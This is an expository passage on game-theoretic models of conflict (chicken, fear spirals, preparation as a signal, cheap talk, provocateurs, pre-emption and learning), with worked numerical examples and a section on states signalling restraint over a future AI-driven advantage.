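If two agents in a game of chicken know each other's costs, either may end up giving way, and the payoffs do not determine which. Private costs can remove this ambiguity if the agents are uncertain enough about each other's types. In *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström give a condition that guarantees a single equilibrium. In the payoff table's symbols it is

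F′(c) < 1 / |d − µ| for every possible cost c,

where F′(c) is the density of types at cost c. The density must be low everywhere, so types cannot bunch closely around any one cost. With a uniform distribution, the range of costs must be wider than the gap between d and µ. In the example the range is 12 and the gap is 6.

The condition limits how strongly agents react to each other. If the counterpart's cutoff moves slightly, p changes by F′ times that movement, and the agent's own best cutoff changes by |d − µ| times the change in p. Under the condition, the agent's cutoff always moves less than its counterpart's. There can therefore be at most one equilibrium, because between two equilibria each agent's cutoff would have to change by less than the other's, which is impossible.

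If costs were instead uniform between 5 and 9, the range would be 4 and the condition would fail. The game would then have three equilibria. In one, both agents use a cutoff of 7 and strike half the time. In the other two, one agent always strikes and the other always holds. The condition also applies when d is larger than µ, and it is sufficient but not necessary. The earlier example, with costs between 0 and 8, d = 10 and µ = 0.4, fails it, but its only equilibrium is universal striking.

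There is a single equilibrium only if both agents' costs are uncertain. Baliga and Sjöström (2019) point out in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* that several equilibria return if one side is known to be an opportunist. Suppose one agent's cost is known to be 7, while its counterpart's is uniform between 0 and 12. If the counterpart expects the first agent to hold, it strikes five times in six, and the first agent does best to hold. If the counterpart expects a strike, it strikes only one time in three, and the first agent does best to strike. An agent could gain by making its reluctance known under the fear of aggressors, but here doing so may invite an attack.

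### Staking a claim

It is not obvious why µ would be larger than d in a war over territory. Baliga and Sjöström explain it in *Causes of War* with a bargaining game that builds on work by Vincent Crawford and by Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen. Two countries each hold half of a divisible resource worth 1. Each decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to challenge this division by trying to commit itself to a larger share, for example by sending troops across the line.

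An attempt to commit has a private cost and succeeds with probability q. A country that succeeds can no longer retreat without an intolerable loss of face. If neither country commits itself, the division stands. If both do, their demands are incompatible and they fight. If only one does, the other can concede or fight. In a war, each side has an even chance of winning everything and bears a cost φ.

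If utility is linear, so that each extra unit of the resource is worth the same, a war is worth 0.5 − φ to each side. An uncommitted country will therefore accept any share of at least 0.5 − φ, so its challenger leaves it exactly that much and demands the rest. If φ = 0.2, the challenger demands 0.7 and leaves 0.3.

With q = 0.5, an attempt against a passive counterpart has an even chance of gaining 0.2, so it is worth 0.1 before its cost. Against a counterpart that also makes an attempt, it is worth only 0.05, because the country gains only if the counterpart's attempt fails. If the counterpart succeeds, the country gets 0.3 whether it concedes or fights. These two values correspond to µ and d, and the cutoff is 0.1 − 0.05p. If attempt costs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.2, the cutoff is 0.08 and 40 per cent of types make an attempt. War requires both countries to attempt and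 succeed, so its probability is 0.4² × 0.5², or 4 per cent.

Both countries would be better off if they could agree beforehand not to attempt commitments. Baliga and Sjöström assume that the countries cannot make such an agreement, following Schelling, who saw these tactics as part of bargaining itself. Schelling imagined two people haggling by letter, each of whom posts a binding final offer before the other's arrives. Baliga and Sjöström cite the 1962 war between China and India as an example. Both armies had moved into contested mountain regions, and neither side could then back down.

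### Why a costlier war can tempt challengers

If the cost of war rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the share that makes an attempt rises from 40 to 55 per cent, and the probability of war rises from 4 to 7.4 per cent. The victim of a lone challenge would now lose more by fighting, so the challenger can demand 0.8 instead of 0.7. The higher cost does not discourage attempts, because a country that faces a committed opponent loses just as much by conceding as by fighting.

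Once φ reaches 0.5, the demand cannot grow any further, because an uncommitted country would already give up everything to avoid a war. The table extends the example past that point.

| Cost of war | Demand | Share that makes an attempt | Probability of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 40% | 4% |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 55% | 7.4% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 77% | 15% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 67% | 11% |

*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* proves the same rise and fall for a version in which every attempt succeeds. Baliga and Sjöström connect it with what strategists call the stability-instability paradox, and suggest that it may explain why the Cold War had so many provocations and proxy wars. In an exchange they retell, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told an American visitor that Berlin was not worth a war to the United States. When the visitor asked whether it was worth one to the Soviet Union, Khrushchev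 said no, but "you are the ones that have to cross a frontier".

The model makes a lone challenge quite safe, because the challenger knows exactly how much its victim will concede. If the victim also had private information about how much a war would hurt it, a challenger might ask for too much and start a war even as the only challenger. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that this would make challenges less attractive. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (2025) also reaches a mixed result on more destructive wars. If a conventional war might accidentally escalate to a nuclear one, a state may need either more or fewer conventional forces to deter an attack than it would in a world without nuclear weapons.

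### How to tell which case holds

Whether a tough opponent is a reason to back down depends largely on whether backing down can avoid a clash. In the bargaining game, it can. *Causes of War* also has a game in which striking means attacking, so a single strike starts a war. A lone attacker wins with probability 0.5 + θ, where θ is the first-strike advantage. An agent that holds against an attacker still ends up at war and gives up the advantage of striking first.

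With linear utility, d in this game is θ and µ is θ − φ, so d is larger than µ however damaging the war is. If θ = 0.3, for example, raising φ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers µ from 0.2 to 0.1 and leaves d at 0.3. A more damaging war therefore reduces the temptation to attack, whereas in the bargaining game it increased the temptation to challenge. An agent that knows only that a clash would be ruinous cannot tell which case it is in.

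When giving way is possible, whether a tough opponent is a reason to back down depends on the cost of a clash and the size of the first-mover advantage. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, a lone challenger that meets resistance wins with probability 0.5 + θ, while two challengers have even chances. Suppose each unit of a country's own half is worth 1.5 to it, each unit of the other half is worth 0.5, and a conflict costs 0.1. If a lone challenger has an even chance of winning, a challenge is worth, before subtracting the cost of making it, 0.12 against a passive counterpart and nothing against another challenger. If a lone challenger wins 80 per cent of the time, these figures become 0.22 and 0.30, so an aggressive counterpart becomes a reason to challenge.

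The switch happens when a lone challenger's chance of winning is 67.5 per cent. If the loss from a conflict is 0.2, it happens at 72.5 per cent, and if the loss is 0.25 or more, it never happens. The switch also requires each side to value what it has more than what it might take. If a country would rather gamble on taking everything, perhaps because its prestige depends on holding the whole territory, the game stays close to chicken no matter how large the first-mover advantage is.

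An agent should ask whether an agent that is struck first can still retaliate. If it can, striking first gains little and a clash harms both. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) observes that states which can survive a surprise attack can wait to see what others do. He also notes that a stag hunt turns into chicken if mutual conflict becomes the worst outcome for both sides. But in *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) writes that although nuclear weapons were fairly safe from attack, the systems for commanding them were not, which could give leaders a reason to strike first.

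Whether a tough opponent is a reason to back down can change with technology. Baliga and Sjöström describe how mobile siege cannon gave attackers the advantage in the late 1400s, until a new fort design ended it.

### Looking tough

The table gives the share of counterpart types that strike, given what they expect the agent to do. The "fear" column uses the example from the opening section (d = 10, µ = 1, costs between 0 and 15). The "chicken" column uses µ = 10, d = 4 and costs between 0 and 12.

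| What the counterpart expects | Fear | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| The agent will certainly hold | 7% | 83% |
| The agent will act as in equilibrium | 17% | 56% |
| The agent will certainly strike | 67% | 33% |

In the game of chicken, an agent that convinces its counterpart that it will strike cuts the risk of a strike from 56 to 33 per cent, but in the fear case, doing the same quadruples the risk.

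In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2010) find that weapons always deter when each side has complete information, but that larger stocks of weapons can make peace easier or harder to sustain when each side is unsure what the other will do.

A defence that reduces its owner's losses in war, such as a missile shield, does not always follow the pattern in the table. Baliga and Sjöström find that it usually discourages challenges in both cases, because the owner will concede less to a challenger. The exception is an owner that would lose so much in a war that it would concede everything. Reducing those losses slightly makes this owner more aggressive without reducing what others can demand from it, so the defence discourages challenges in chicken but encourages them in the fear case. A very effective shield might also reduce losses enough to turn chicken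 into the fear case, where looking weak would no longer be the main danger.

### The cost of a mistaken diagnosis

Jervis associates the two mistakes with the two world wars. In his "spiral" model, based on the First World War, each side exaggerates the other's hostility and relies on threats that confirm the other's fears. In his deterrence model, based on the Second, an aggressor underestimates its opponents' willingness to fight and sees their compromises as weakness.

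Neither war fits its model neatly. Baliga and Sjöström treat 1914 as a mistaken diagnosis, because German and British planners believed that attackers had the advantage when trenches had given it to defenders. But Jervis doubts that correcting this belief would have been enough to prevent the war, since Germany also feared that its position would worsen with time. Jervis also argues that both Hitler and his opponents preferred war to the concessions that peace would have required. In the payoff table's terms, Hitler was a committed aggressor, whom neither threats nor reassurance could have stopped. Had Britain and France understood him, they would still have fought, but earlier and on better terms.

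Jervis also reports that Richard Perle, a former US assistant secretary of defense, advised building up arms when in doubt about Soviet intentions. Perle reasoned that if the Soviet Union turned out to be peaceful, the US would only have wasted money. His reasoning is roughly right in chicken, but in the fear case the build-up could provoke an attack.

Doubt about others' intentions may be impossible to remove, so Jervis recommends policies that will not fail disastrously if the judgment of those intentions is wrong. He would combine firmness with reassurance, though he admits that nobody had fully worked out how to do this.

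In both of the table's examples, an agent with a cost of 11 holds. Suppose it can make its counterpart fully believe either that it will strike or that it will hold. In the fear case, looking certain to strike raises its expected loss by 5, while looking certain to hold lowers it by 1. In chicken, looking certain to strike lowers the expected loss by 0.9, while looking certain to hold raises it by 1.1. The agent should therefore bluff only if it thinks the probability of the fear case is below 15 per cent, and reassure its counterpart only if it thinks that probability is above 53 per cent. In between, it does best to leave its counterpart's expectations alone.

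## Holding back as a signal, and what mere messages can achieve

Where fear drives conflict, a security-seeker wants its counterpart to know that it seeks only security. An aggressor would claim the same, so the security-seeker may have to do something that an aggressor would not want to copy.

### Giving up the means to attack

In Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, a state can show that it is peaceful by visibly not building weapons, because an aggressor that did the same would lose its chance to attack. A state that only wants security gives up less, though it risks facing an attack unarmed.

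The signal works only if the risk is moderate. Kydd points out that a concession with no military value would be cheap talk, which an aggressive state would readily copy. But if a concession is too dangerous, even security-seekers will not make it.

Each state in Kydd's model also has some private intelligence about the other, so some security-seekers are trusting and others are fearful. In one equilibrium, only the trusting ones refrain from building arms. The fearful ones build, which gives the other state good reason to become more suspicious of them, even without any psychological bias. Kydd finds that weak states, and states for which arms races and wars are especially damaging, are the most likely to refrain.

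### A preparation stage

Baliga and Sjöström give a simplified version in *Causes of War*, using their game in which a single strike starts a war. Suppose that utility is linear and each agent holds half of a resource worth 1. A war costs each side 0.2, and the winner takes the whole resource. Two attackers have even chances of winning, but a first-strike advantage of 0.3 raises a lone attacker's chance to 0.8. The agent's payoffs are as follows.

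| | Counterpart strikes | Counterpart holds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent strikes | 0.3 − c | 0.6 − c |
| Agent holds | 0 | 0.5 |

In the strike rule, µ is 0.1 and d is 0.3. If costs are uniform between 0 and 0.29, about 34 per cent of agents are committed aggressors and the rest are security-seekers. Fear spreads as before. The cutoff starts at 0.1 and passes 0.29 in the seventh round, so every agent strikes and war is certain.

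An extended version of the game adds an earlier stage in which each agent, knowing its own cost, decides whether to prepare for war. Preparing is free, but only a prepared agent can strike. Each agent sees whether the other has prepared, and then both choose simultaneously whether to strike or hold. An agent that hasn't prepared has visibly committed itself to holding.

In equilibrium, only agents with costs below about 0.145 prepare. Aggressors prepare and always strike. A prepared security-seeker strikes only if its counterpart has also prepared, because an unprepared counterpart poses no threat.

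To see where the cutoff comes from, consider a security-seeker with cost c. Its decision to prepare makes no difference if its counterpart is unprepared, since they will then have peace either way. If its counterpart is an aggressor, staying unprepared gives it 0 instead of 0.3 − c. If its counterpart is a prepared security-seeker, staying unprepared prevents a war and gives it 0.5 instead of 0.3 − c, a gain of 0.2 + c. Aggressors have costs between 0 and 0.1, and prepared security-seekers have costs between 0.1 and the cutoff z. An agent at the cutoff is indifferent, so

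0.1 × (0.3 − z) = (z − 0.1) × (0.2 + z),

which gives z ≈ 0.145. Agents with higher costs have less to lose by staying unprepared and more to gain. Half of all agents therefore do not prepare.

| Encounter | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents are prepared | 25% | Both strike |
| An aggressor meets an unprepared agent | 34% | The aggressor strikes alone |
| A prepared security-seeker meets an unprepared agent | 16% | Peace |
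| Both agents are unprepared | 25% | Peace |

The probability of peace rises from zero to about 41 per cent. Some avoidable wars remain. In about 2 per cent of encounters, two security-seekers both prepare, and each then attacks because the other did. Baliga and Sjöström see this as the essence of the spiral model.

### Who pays for the signal

The loss falls on unprepared agents that meet an aggressor. Such an agent has a 20 per cent chance of winning the war, but the cost of the war cancels out the expected gain, so it gets 0. An agent with a cost of 0.2 would have got 0.1 if it had prepared. The aggressor gets 0.3 more than it would have got against a prepared counterpart.

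The agent with a cost of 0.2 still gets more on average by not preparing (0.328) than by preparing (0.300). Without the preparation stage, it would get only 0.1. Aggressors do not copy this agent, because by staying unprepared they would lose the chance to attack agents that cannot strike back. An aggressor with a cost of 0.05 gets 0.40 by preparing but would get only 0.328 by staying unprepared.

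Universal preparation is no longer an equilibrium in this example. If every counterpart prepared, an unprepared agent would still get 0.328 on average, because prepared security-seekers would leave it alone, while a prepared agent would get at most 0.3. Baliga and Sjöström show that some security-seekers will stay unprepared if aggressors are rare enough, which with these payoffs means a share below 60 per cent.

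The model assumes that an agent cannot strike without preparing and that its counterpart can see whether it has prepared. If agents could prepare in secret, an aggressor could look unprepared and attack anyway, so the signal would lose its value.

### Why peaceful agents cannot simply say so

*Arms Races and Negotiations*, by Baliga and Sjöström, examines whether cheap talk can help when agents have no visible way to disarm. In the earlier example, 5 per cent of agents are committed aggressors and fear makes everyone strike, with d = 10, µ = 0.4 and costs uniform between 0 and 8. Now both agents simultaneously announce "dove" or "hawk" before acting. The announcements don't directly affect payoffs, and an agent that says "dove" can still strike.

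Agents that lose little by striking would rather say "dove" than "hawk", because an agent that hears "hawk" learns that its counterpart is more likely than average to strike, and is inclined to strike in self-defence. A plan for the first group to say "hawk" and for agents that lose a lot by striking to say "dove" therefore fails.

Baliga and Sjöström prove that no version of this plan works under the multiplier condition. Two agents that say "hawk" always fight, because fear spreads among low-cost types just as it did in the whole population. An aggressor will say "hawk" only if that makes its counterpart at least as likely to hold as saying "dove" would. So some agents that say "dove" must hold when they hear "hawk", a risk they would take only if some agents that say "hawk" also held when they heard "dove". But then the type on the border between the two groups strictly prefers one message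 when it should find both equally good, so the only consistent outcome is that everyone strikes, whatever they say.

### Why the middle says "hawk"

The plan that does work has three groups. Baliga and Sjöström call them very tough, fairly tough and normal.

| Group | Costs in the example | Share of agents | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | Below 1.52 | 19% | "Dove" |
| Fairly tough | 1.52 to 2.87 | 17% | "Hawk" |
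| Normal | Above 2.87 | 64% | "Dove" |

If both agents say "hawk", both hold. Each has revealed that it is not an aggressor, and each prefers to hold if the other does. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both strike. If both say "dove", normal agents hold and very tough agents strike.

This works because every agent wants its counterpart to hold, and security-seekers also want to know what their counterpart will do, so that they can do the same. Saying "dove" is better for getting the counterpart to hold, which it then does 64 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent after "hawk". But an agent that says "hawk" can always tell from the reply what its counterpart will do.

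The table gives the expected payoffs of three agents. Without messages each would strike and be struck, and would get minus its cost.

| Cost of striking | Say "hawk" | Say "dove" and always strike | Say "dove" and hold if the counterpart says it too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.13 | **0.06** | −1.94 |
| 2 | **−1.66** | −1.74 | −2.24 |
| 6 | −4.99 | −5.74 | **−2.91** |

The agent with a cost of 0.2 is an aggressor and wants as many victims as possible, so it says "dove". The agent with a cost of 6 strongly prefers not to strike and accepts some risk of being a victim to avoid it. The agent with a cost of 2 would rather strike than take that risk, but it still wants to avoid a needless fight, so it says "hawk" and gets peace with others like itself.

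The fairly tough agents also protect the normal ones from the spread of fear. About 23 per cent of the agents that say "dove" are very tough, which raises the cutoff to 0.4 + 0.23 × 9.6, or about 2.6. In the whole population, fear would spread further, but here the agents with costs just below 2.6 have said "hawk" and are no longer in the pool. The lowest cost among the remaining security-seekers is 2.87, so the spread stops. Baliga and Sjöström call the fairly tough agents a firewall.

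### How rare aggressors have to be

*Arms Races and Negotiations* states in Theorem 2 that, for any probability below 1, agents hold with at least that probability in some equilibrium with messages if µ is small enough, meaning that committed aggressors are rare enough. The table applies the paper's equations to the example with three values of µ.

| µ | Committed aggressors | Very tough agents | Both hold | Only one strikes |
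|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5% | 19% | 44% | 24% |
| 0.04 | 0.5% | 11% | 73% | 19% |
| 0.004 | 0.05% | 4% | 90% | 8% |

Without messages, everyone would strike in all three cases. Messages bring a large improvement, but only if aggressors are very rare. Even when only one agent in 2,000 is an aggressor, 4 per cent of agents are very tough. Most of these are security-seekers that say "dove" and then strike because they fear their counterpart will do the same.

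When only one agent strikes, a very tough agent has deceived a normal one. No exchange of messages can prevent this entirely without making war certain. A peaceful agent could protect itself only if aggressors revealed themselves, and they have no reason to.

Good outcomes are also not guaranteed. In one equilibrium, agents ignore the messages and everyone strikes. Another equilibrium has the same three groups as the better one, but in different proportions. When µ is 0.004, both agents hold only about half the time in this equilibrium, compared with 90 per cent in the better one.

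Baliga and Sjöström find historical parallels for all three groups. Britain behaved like a normal type in 1912, when it sought friendly talks with Germany to avoid a naval race but was prepared to build more warships if the talks failed. Hitler behaved like a very tough type in 1935, when he signed a naval agreement he did not intend to keep. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" but later concluded successful arms control talks with it, as a fairly tough type might. These cases illustrate the strategies but do not test the theory, because the motives are inferred from later events.

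Talk does not help with some other causes of conflict, such as a prisoner's dilemma or a faulty warning system like the one in Schelling's model. It also fails if all security-seekers have low costs, because none is then averse enough to war to take the gamble that normal types take.

### Aumann's objection

Game theorist Robert Aumann raised a well-known doubt about whether talk can help at all in a stag hunt, in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). In his example, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 8. (Subtracting 9 gives the payoff table with c = 2, µ = 1 and d = 9, where hunting stag corresponds to holding.)

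Suppose one hunter promises to hunt stag. A hunter who plans to hunt rabbits would make the same promise, because that hunter gets 8 if the other believes the promise and 7 if not. The promise therefore gives no information about what the hunter will do. The same is true of a promise to hold, since every agent wants its counterpart to hold.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, distinguish two properties a message can have. A message is self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry it out once the listener believes it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. The promise to hunt stag is self-committing but not self-signalling. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge that Aumann's argument has force but suspect that talk would still do a good deal to help the hunters coordinate on hunting stag.

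Experiments give some support to both sides. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) had people play simple coordination games with and without non-binding messages. Without messages, players settled on the worse equilibrium, and messages moved them towards the better one. But agreements were fragile when each player strictly preferred the other to make a particular choice, as Aumann had predicted.

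The equilibrium with three groups suggests a different reply to the objection. Aumann's hunters have known payoffs, so they have nothing to reveal about themselves. When costs are private, agents differ in how much they value knowing what their counterpart will do, and this difference is enough to make them choose different messages. The objection still applies to the message "dove", which both the most and the least dangerous agents send. But "hawk" shows that its sender is not a committed aggressor, because no committed aggressor wants to send it.

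### Messages from an interested outsider

Messages from an outsider can also make conflict more likely. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) adds an outsider that knows agent A's cost but not agent B's, and can make a public statement before they act. The outsider is a provocateur that wants A to strike and B to hold, and both agents know this.

The opening section's example shows how this works, with d = 10, µ = 1 and costs uniform between 0 and 15.

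A provocation makes B more likely to strike, which the provocateur dislikes, so it is worth making only if it also changes what A does. A will strike anyway if its cost is very low and hold anyway if its cost is very high. The provocateur therefore provokes only when A's cost is in the middle, between 3.11 and 7 in this example.

B can work this out. When it hears a provocation, it knows that A is one of the types that will strike in response, so B strikes too unless its own cost is above 10. B therefore strikes with probability two thirds, which raises A's cutoff to 1 + 9 × 2/3, or 7, so A strikes. Each agent attacks because it correctly expects the other to. A would have held back if nobody had spoken and B had expected A to hold back.

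The provocateur's silence is harmful too, because B learns from it that A's cost is not between 3.11 and 7. Agents in that range would have held back without a provocateur, so ruling them out makes A look more dangerous. B's cutoff is 3.52 after silence and 2.5 when there is no provocateur. Baliga and Sjöström compare this to the dog that did not bark in a Sherlock Holmes story.

| | No provocateur | With a provocateur |
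|---|---|---|
| A strikes | 17% | 47% |
| B strikes | 17% | 35% |
| Both hold | 69% | 41% |

Both agents are worse off, whatever their type. This includes aggressive types of A that share the provocateur's goals, because B is more likely to strike them. One of Baliga and Sjöström's examples is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000, which helped spark the Second Intifada. Another is the December 2001 attack on the Indian parliament by militants they describe as sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence agency. India mobilised for war, and Pakistan moved troops from its Afghan border to its Indian one.

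In one equilibrium, the agents ignore the provocateur. But once they expect provocations to matter, neither can safely be the only one to ignore them. An appeal for calm is open to Aumann's objection that an agent planning to strike would make the same appeal. A leader who does not react may also look weak and lose support at home. Baliga and Sjöström find that if the political reward for a tough response is large enough, provocation can become part of the only equilibrium.

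A pacifist outsider cannot undo this. When fear drives conflict, a pacifist would always send whichever message calmed both sides, so the message would carry no information. In chicken, however, a pacifist can hold a peace rally when A is inclined to strike but could be deterred. The rally makes B more likely to strike, and A backs down for fear of B. A provocateur has no influence in that game, because any message that made B more likely to strike would make A less likely to.

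### Promising not to use a decisive advantage

The signals discussed so far concern agents that could fight each other now. *Demonstrating Restraint* examines a state that expects AI to give it a decisive advantage later and wants to show that it would not abuse that advantage. The players are states rather than AI agents, namely the United States and adversaries that might attack it before it gains the advantage.

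In the paper's model, state A is certain to gain the advantage unless state B attacks first. The only private information is A's type, which is either restrained (A would gain nothing by exploiting the advantage) or aggressive (A would gain V). A chooses a signal, and B then decides whether to start a preventive war, which would cost each state w. If B does not attack, A gains the advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. If A exploits it, B loses L, which is larger than w.

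Under the basic assumptions, B cannot learn A's type from any signal. If a signal were enough to prevent an attack, an aggressive A would send it too, wait for its advantage and then decide what to do. It would get at least 0, which is better than losing w in a war. Unpreparedness worked as a signal in Baliga and Sjöström's game because an aggressor that stayed unprepared gave up its chance to strike, but here an aggressive A that sends a peaceful signal can still attack later.

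A signal can still secure peace by making exploitation unprofitable for both types. Whether it can do this depends on when A pays.

| Kind of cost | When A pays | Can it secure restraint? |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it exploits its advantage | Yes, if the cost is at least V |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | No |
| Reducible cost | At once, but it recovers the cost if it holds back | Yes, if the cost is at least V |

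A public pledge ties a state's hands if breaking it would damage the state's reputation. Assets held by a third party, which A would forfeit by exploiting its advantage, are a reducible cost. Sunk and instalment costs fail as signals of restraint because A pays the same amount whether or not it exploits its advantage. To deter an aggressive A, a sunk cost would have to exceed V + w, but a restrained A would then prefer war to paying it.

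The types can separate if an aggressive A would lose more by leaving its advantage unused than by fighting an early war, perhaps because B might later catch up. The penalty for exploitation must then be at least V + w. An aggressive A would rather fight at once than accept such a penalty, while a restrained A would accept it and be safe from attack.

Even a penalty that works may not be enough if A's aims can change, whether through new leadership or the temptations of power. Suppose a restrained government might become aggressive before the advantage arrives, and the penalty would no longer stop it. B will then refrain from attacking only if the probability of such a change is at most w/L. If B would lose ten times as much from exploitation as from a preventive war, it will attack when that probability is above 10 per cent.

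The main practical difficulty is that V, the value of a decisive advantage, could be so large that no ordinary loss of reputation would outweigh it. A state with such an advantage might also no longer care what others thought. Money put aside today might look trivial once AI had made the economy much larger. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its commitment. But a state with overwhelming power might be able to take them back by force.

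If the state could make exploitation impossible, it would not have to decide how much to give up to signal restraint. It might do this by guaranteeing that its AI systems lack the dangerous capabilities, or that they would refuse to help attack another country. But developers cannot yet make systems refuse reliably, and an adversary would have to be sure that no secret system existed. Even a harmless system might help build a dangerous successor, or make discoveries that people could turn into weapons.

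The demands are less severe if B doubts that a decisive advantage is possible or that the United States would abuse it. In the model, without a signal, B attacks only if it puts the probability that A is aggressive above w/L. If B starts just above that level, modest evidence of good intentions might be enough to prevent a war. *Demonstrating Restraint* therefore recommends combining several weak measures, such as sustaining diplomacy, strengthening congressional control over the use of force, and writing respect for other states' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI systems should behave. Some of these could backfire. For instance, new limits on secret AI weapons might reassure an adversary about how the United States would use them but also suggest that it was close to having them.

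## When waiting pays: lasting peace, better information and shifts in power

An agent that holds back today can usually still strike tomorrow. Most of the models so far treat the choice as final, so they leave out the value of being able to strike later. Waiting can be valuable because the agent may learn what its counterpart wants, and because peace may bring benefits for as long as it lasts. It can also leave the agent worse off if the counterpart is growing stronger.

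### What an agent can gain by learning

Suppose a counterpart is a committed aggressor with probability π and otherwise never strikes. The agent loses 4 if it strikes, whichever type it faces, and 10 if it is struck. If it can learn nothing more, it chooses between losing 4 for certain and losing 10π on average, so it holds when π is below 0.4.

Now suppose the agent will eventually learn whether its counterpart is an aggressor, but an aggressor has an even chance of striking first. An agent that waits loses nothing if the counterpart is peaceful. If the counterpart is an aggressor, the agent loses 10 half the time, and the other half it learns the truth in time to strike and loses 4. If π is the probability that the counterpart is an aggressor, the expected loss from waiting is 7π. This is less than the 4 it would lose by striking now as long as π is below 4/7, or about 57 per cent. An agent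 that thinks aggression 50 per cent likely should therefore wait, although it should strike if it had no chance to learn more.

If q is the chance that an aggressor strikes before the truth is known, the expected loss from waiting is π(4 + 6q), and waiting is better than striking when π is below 4/(4 + 6q).

| Chance that an aggressor strikes first (q) | Waiting beats striking while π is below | Gain from being able to learn, at π = 0.4 |
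|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.4 |
| 0.25 | 73% | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 1.2 |
| 0.75 | 47% | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 43% | 0.24 |
| 1 | 40% | 0 |

The gain disappears as q approaches one, because the news always comes too late. Evidence that fails to expose some aggressors has the same effect as a higher q, because the agent will keep trusting them until they strike. Peaceful conduct is consistent with many aims, so an agent that expects to see only more of it has little reason to count on learning.

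The illustration also takes q as given. An aggressor that knows the truth is about to come out may act sooner, and a counterpart that is also trying to learn may decide that waiting is too risky.

### Learning while a rival may act first

In *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption*, Bai (2022) models two players that can pay to learn before they act. Each can take a safe action worth 0 or a risky one that is profitable only if an unknown fact is favourable. Whoever takes the risky action first gets more from it. Neither player sees what the other has learned or done. Bai's examples are research races and market entry. The model fits a strike best when both agents are unsure about the same thing, such as whether a first strike would work at all.

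A player loses a little utility for each unit of time it spends learning, and conclusive news may arrive at any moment. Bad news tends to arrive sooner than good news, so a player that has heard nothing becomes more optimistic.

Suppose that being first is worth 1 if the fact is favourable and −1 if it is not, and that coming second is worth 0.4 less. Good news arrives at a rate of 0.6 per unit of time when the fact is favourable, and bad news at a rate of 0.8 when it is not. Learning costs 0.01 per unit of time. Let p be the player's belief that the fact is favourable. With no rival, learning for a moment longer is worthwhile until

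0.8(1 − p) = 0.01,

where the left-hand side is the rate at which bad news saves the player from a loss of 1. The player therefore goes on learning until it is almost 99 per cent sure.

A rival that is also learning adds a second cost. It may receive good news and act first, which happens at a rate of 0.6p and costs the player 0.4. The condition becomes

0.8(1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.24p,

so the player would rather act than go on learning once p passes 76 per cent. Between 76 and 99 per cent, fear of being pre-empted is the only reason to stop learning. Making information free barely helps. A lone player would then learn until it was certain, but a player with a rival would still stop at 77 per cent. With two rivals and the original cost of learning, the limit falls to 62 per cent, and it keeps falling as more join.

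At high enough beliefs, neither player learns anything and both act at once, because each expects the other to. Bai starts this range at the belief where acting simultaneously is worth no more than the safe action, which is 60 per cent if acting together lowers each player's payoff by 0.2. This looks too low. At 60 per cent, acting at once is worth nothing, but a player that expects its rival to act at once could still learn the truth and move second, which is worth about 0.35. Allowing for that option raises the boundary to about 85 per cent, still well below the 99 per cent that a lone player would want. The correction does not change the main conclusion that pre-emption leads to less learning and earlier risky action.

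When both players learn, neither can plan to act at a fixed time, because the other would act just before then. Each learns for a while and then acts at an unpredictable time. Acting first is also a slightly bad sign, since the rival may have received bad news and dropped out.

The outcome changes if coming second is worse than not acting. For some starting beliefs, each player learns for a limited time and takes the safe action if no news arrives. By then, it reasons that if the risky action was worth taking, its rival has probably taken it. Fear of coming second can therefore lead to restraint when a late strike is useless.

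### The value of continued peace

Waiting may also be worthwhile because peace has continuing benefits. In the model of Chassang and Padró i Miquel, two armed groups choose in every period whether to stay peaceful or attack. Each period of peace benefits both, and any attack ends the game with a war. If a period of peace is worth 1 and there is always a 90 per cent chance of another, the value of lasting peace, V, is 10.

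Suppose a war is worth 7 to a group that attacks by surprise, 1 to its victim, and 3 to each group if both attack. If both groups know exactly what peace is worth, they can sustain it whenever that value, V, is at least 7. Peace then depends only on the temptation to launch a surprise attack on a peaceful opponent, which Chassang and Padró i Miquel call the predatory motive. Neither group fears a surprise attack, because neither attacks in a peaceful equilibrium.

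If each group instead has its own slightly inaccurate reading of what peace is worth, neither can be sure that the other will hold. The pre-emptive motive then matters too. It is the difference between fighting from the start and being a victim, here 3 − 1 = 2. Peace survives only if

V − 7 > 3 − 1,

that is, if V is above 9. This holds even when the errors are tiny. It is the risk-dominance rule from the games with similar costs, c > (µ + d)/2, with the value of lasting peace in place of the payoff from a single round. In this example, groups that know the value of peace can stay peaceful if they expect at least seven rounds on average, and groups with private readings need more than nine.

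This difference explains why weapons can have opposite effects. More weapons on both sides make war worse for everyone, including a surprise attacker, so they always weaken the predatory motive. But they may hurt the victim of a surprise attack most, which strengthens the pre-emptive motive.

| Weapons on both sides | Surprise attacker gets | Each gets if both attack | Victim gets | V needed with shared knowledge | V needed with private readings |
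|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 7 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| More | 6.5 | 2.5 | −1 | 6.5 | 10 |
| Enough to destroy everything | −20 | −20 | −20 | Any | Any |

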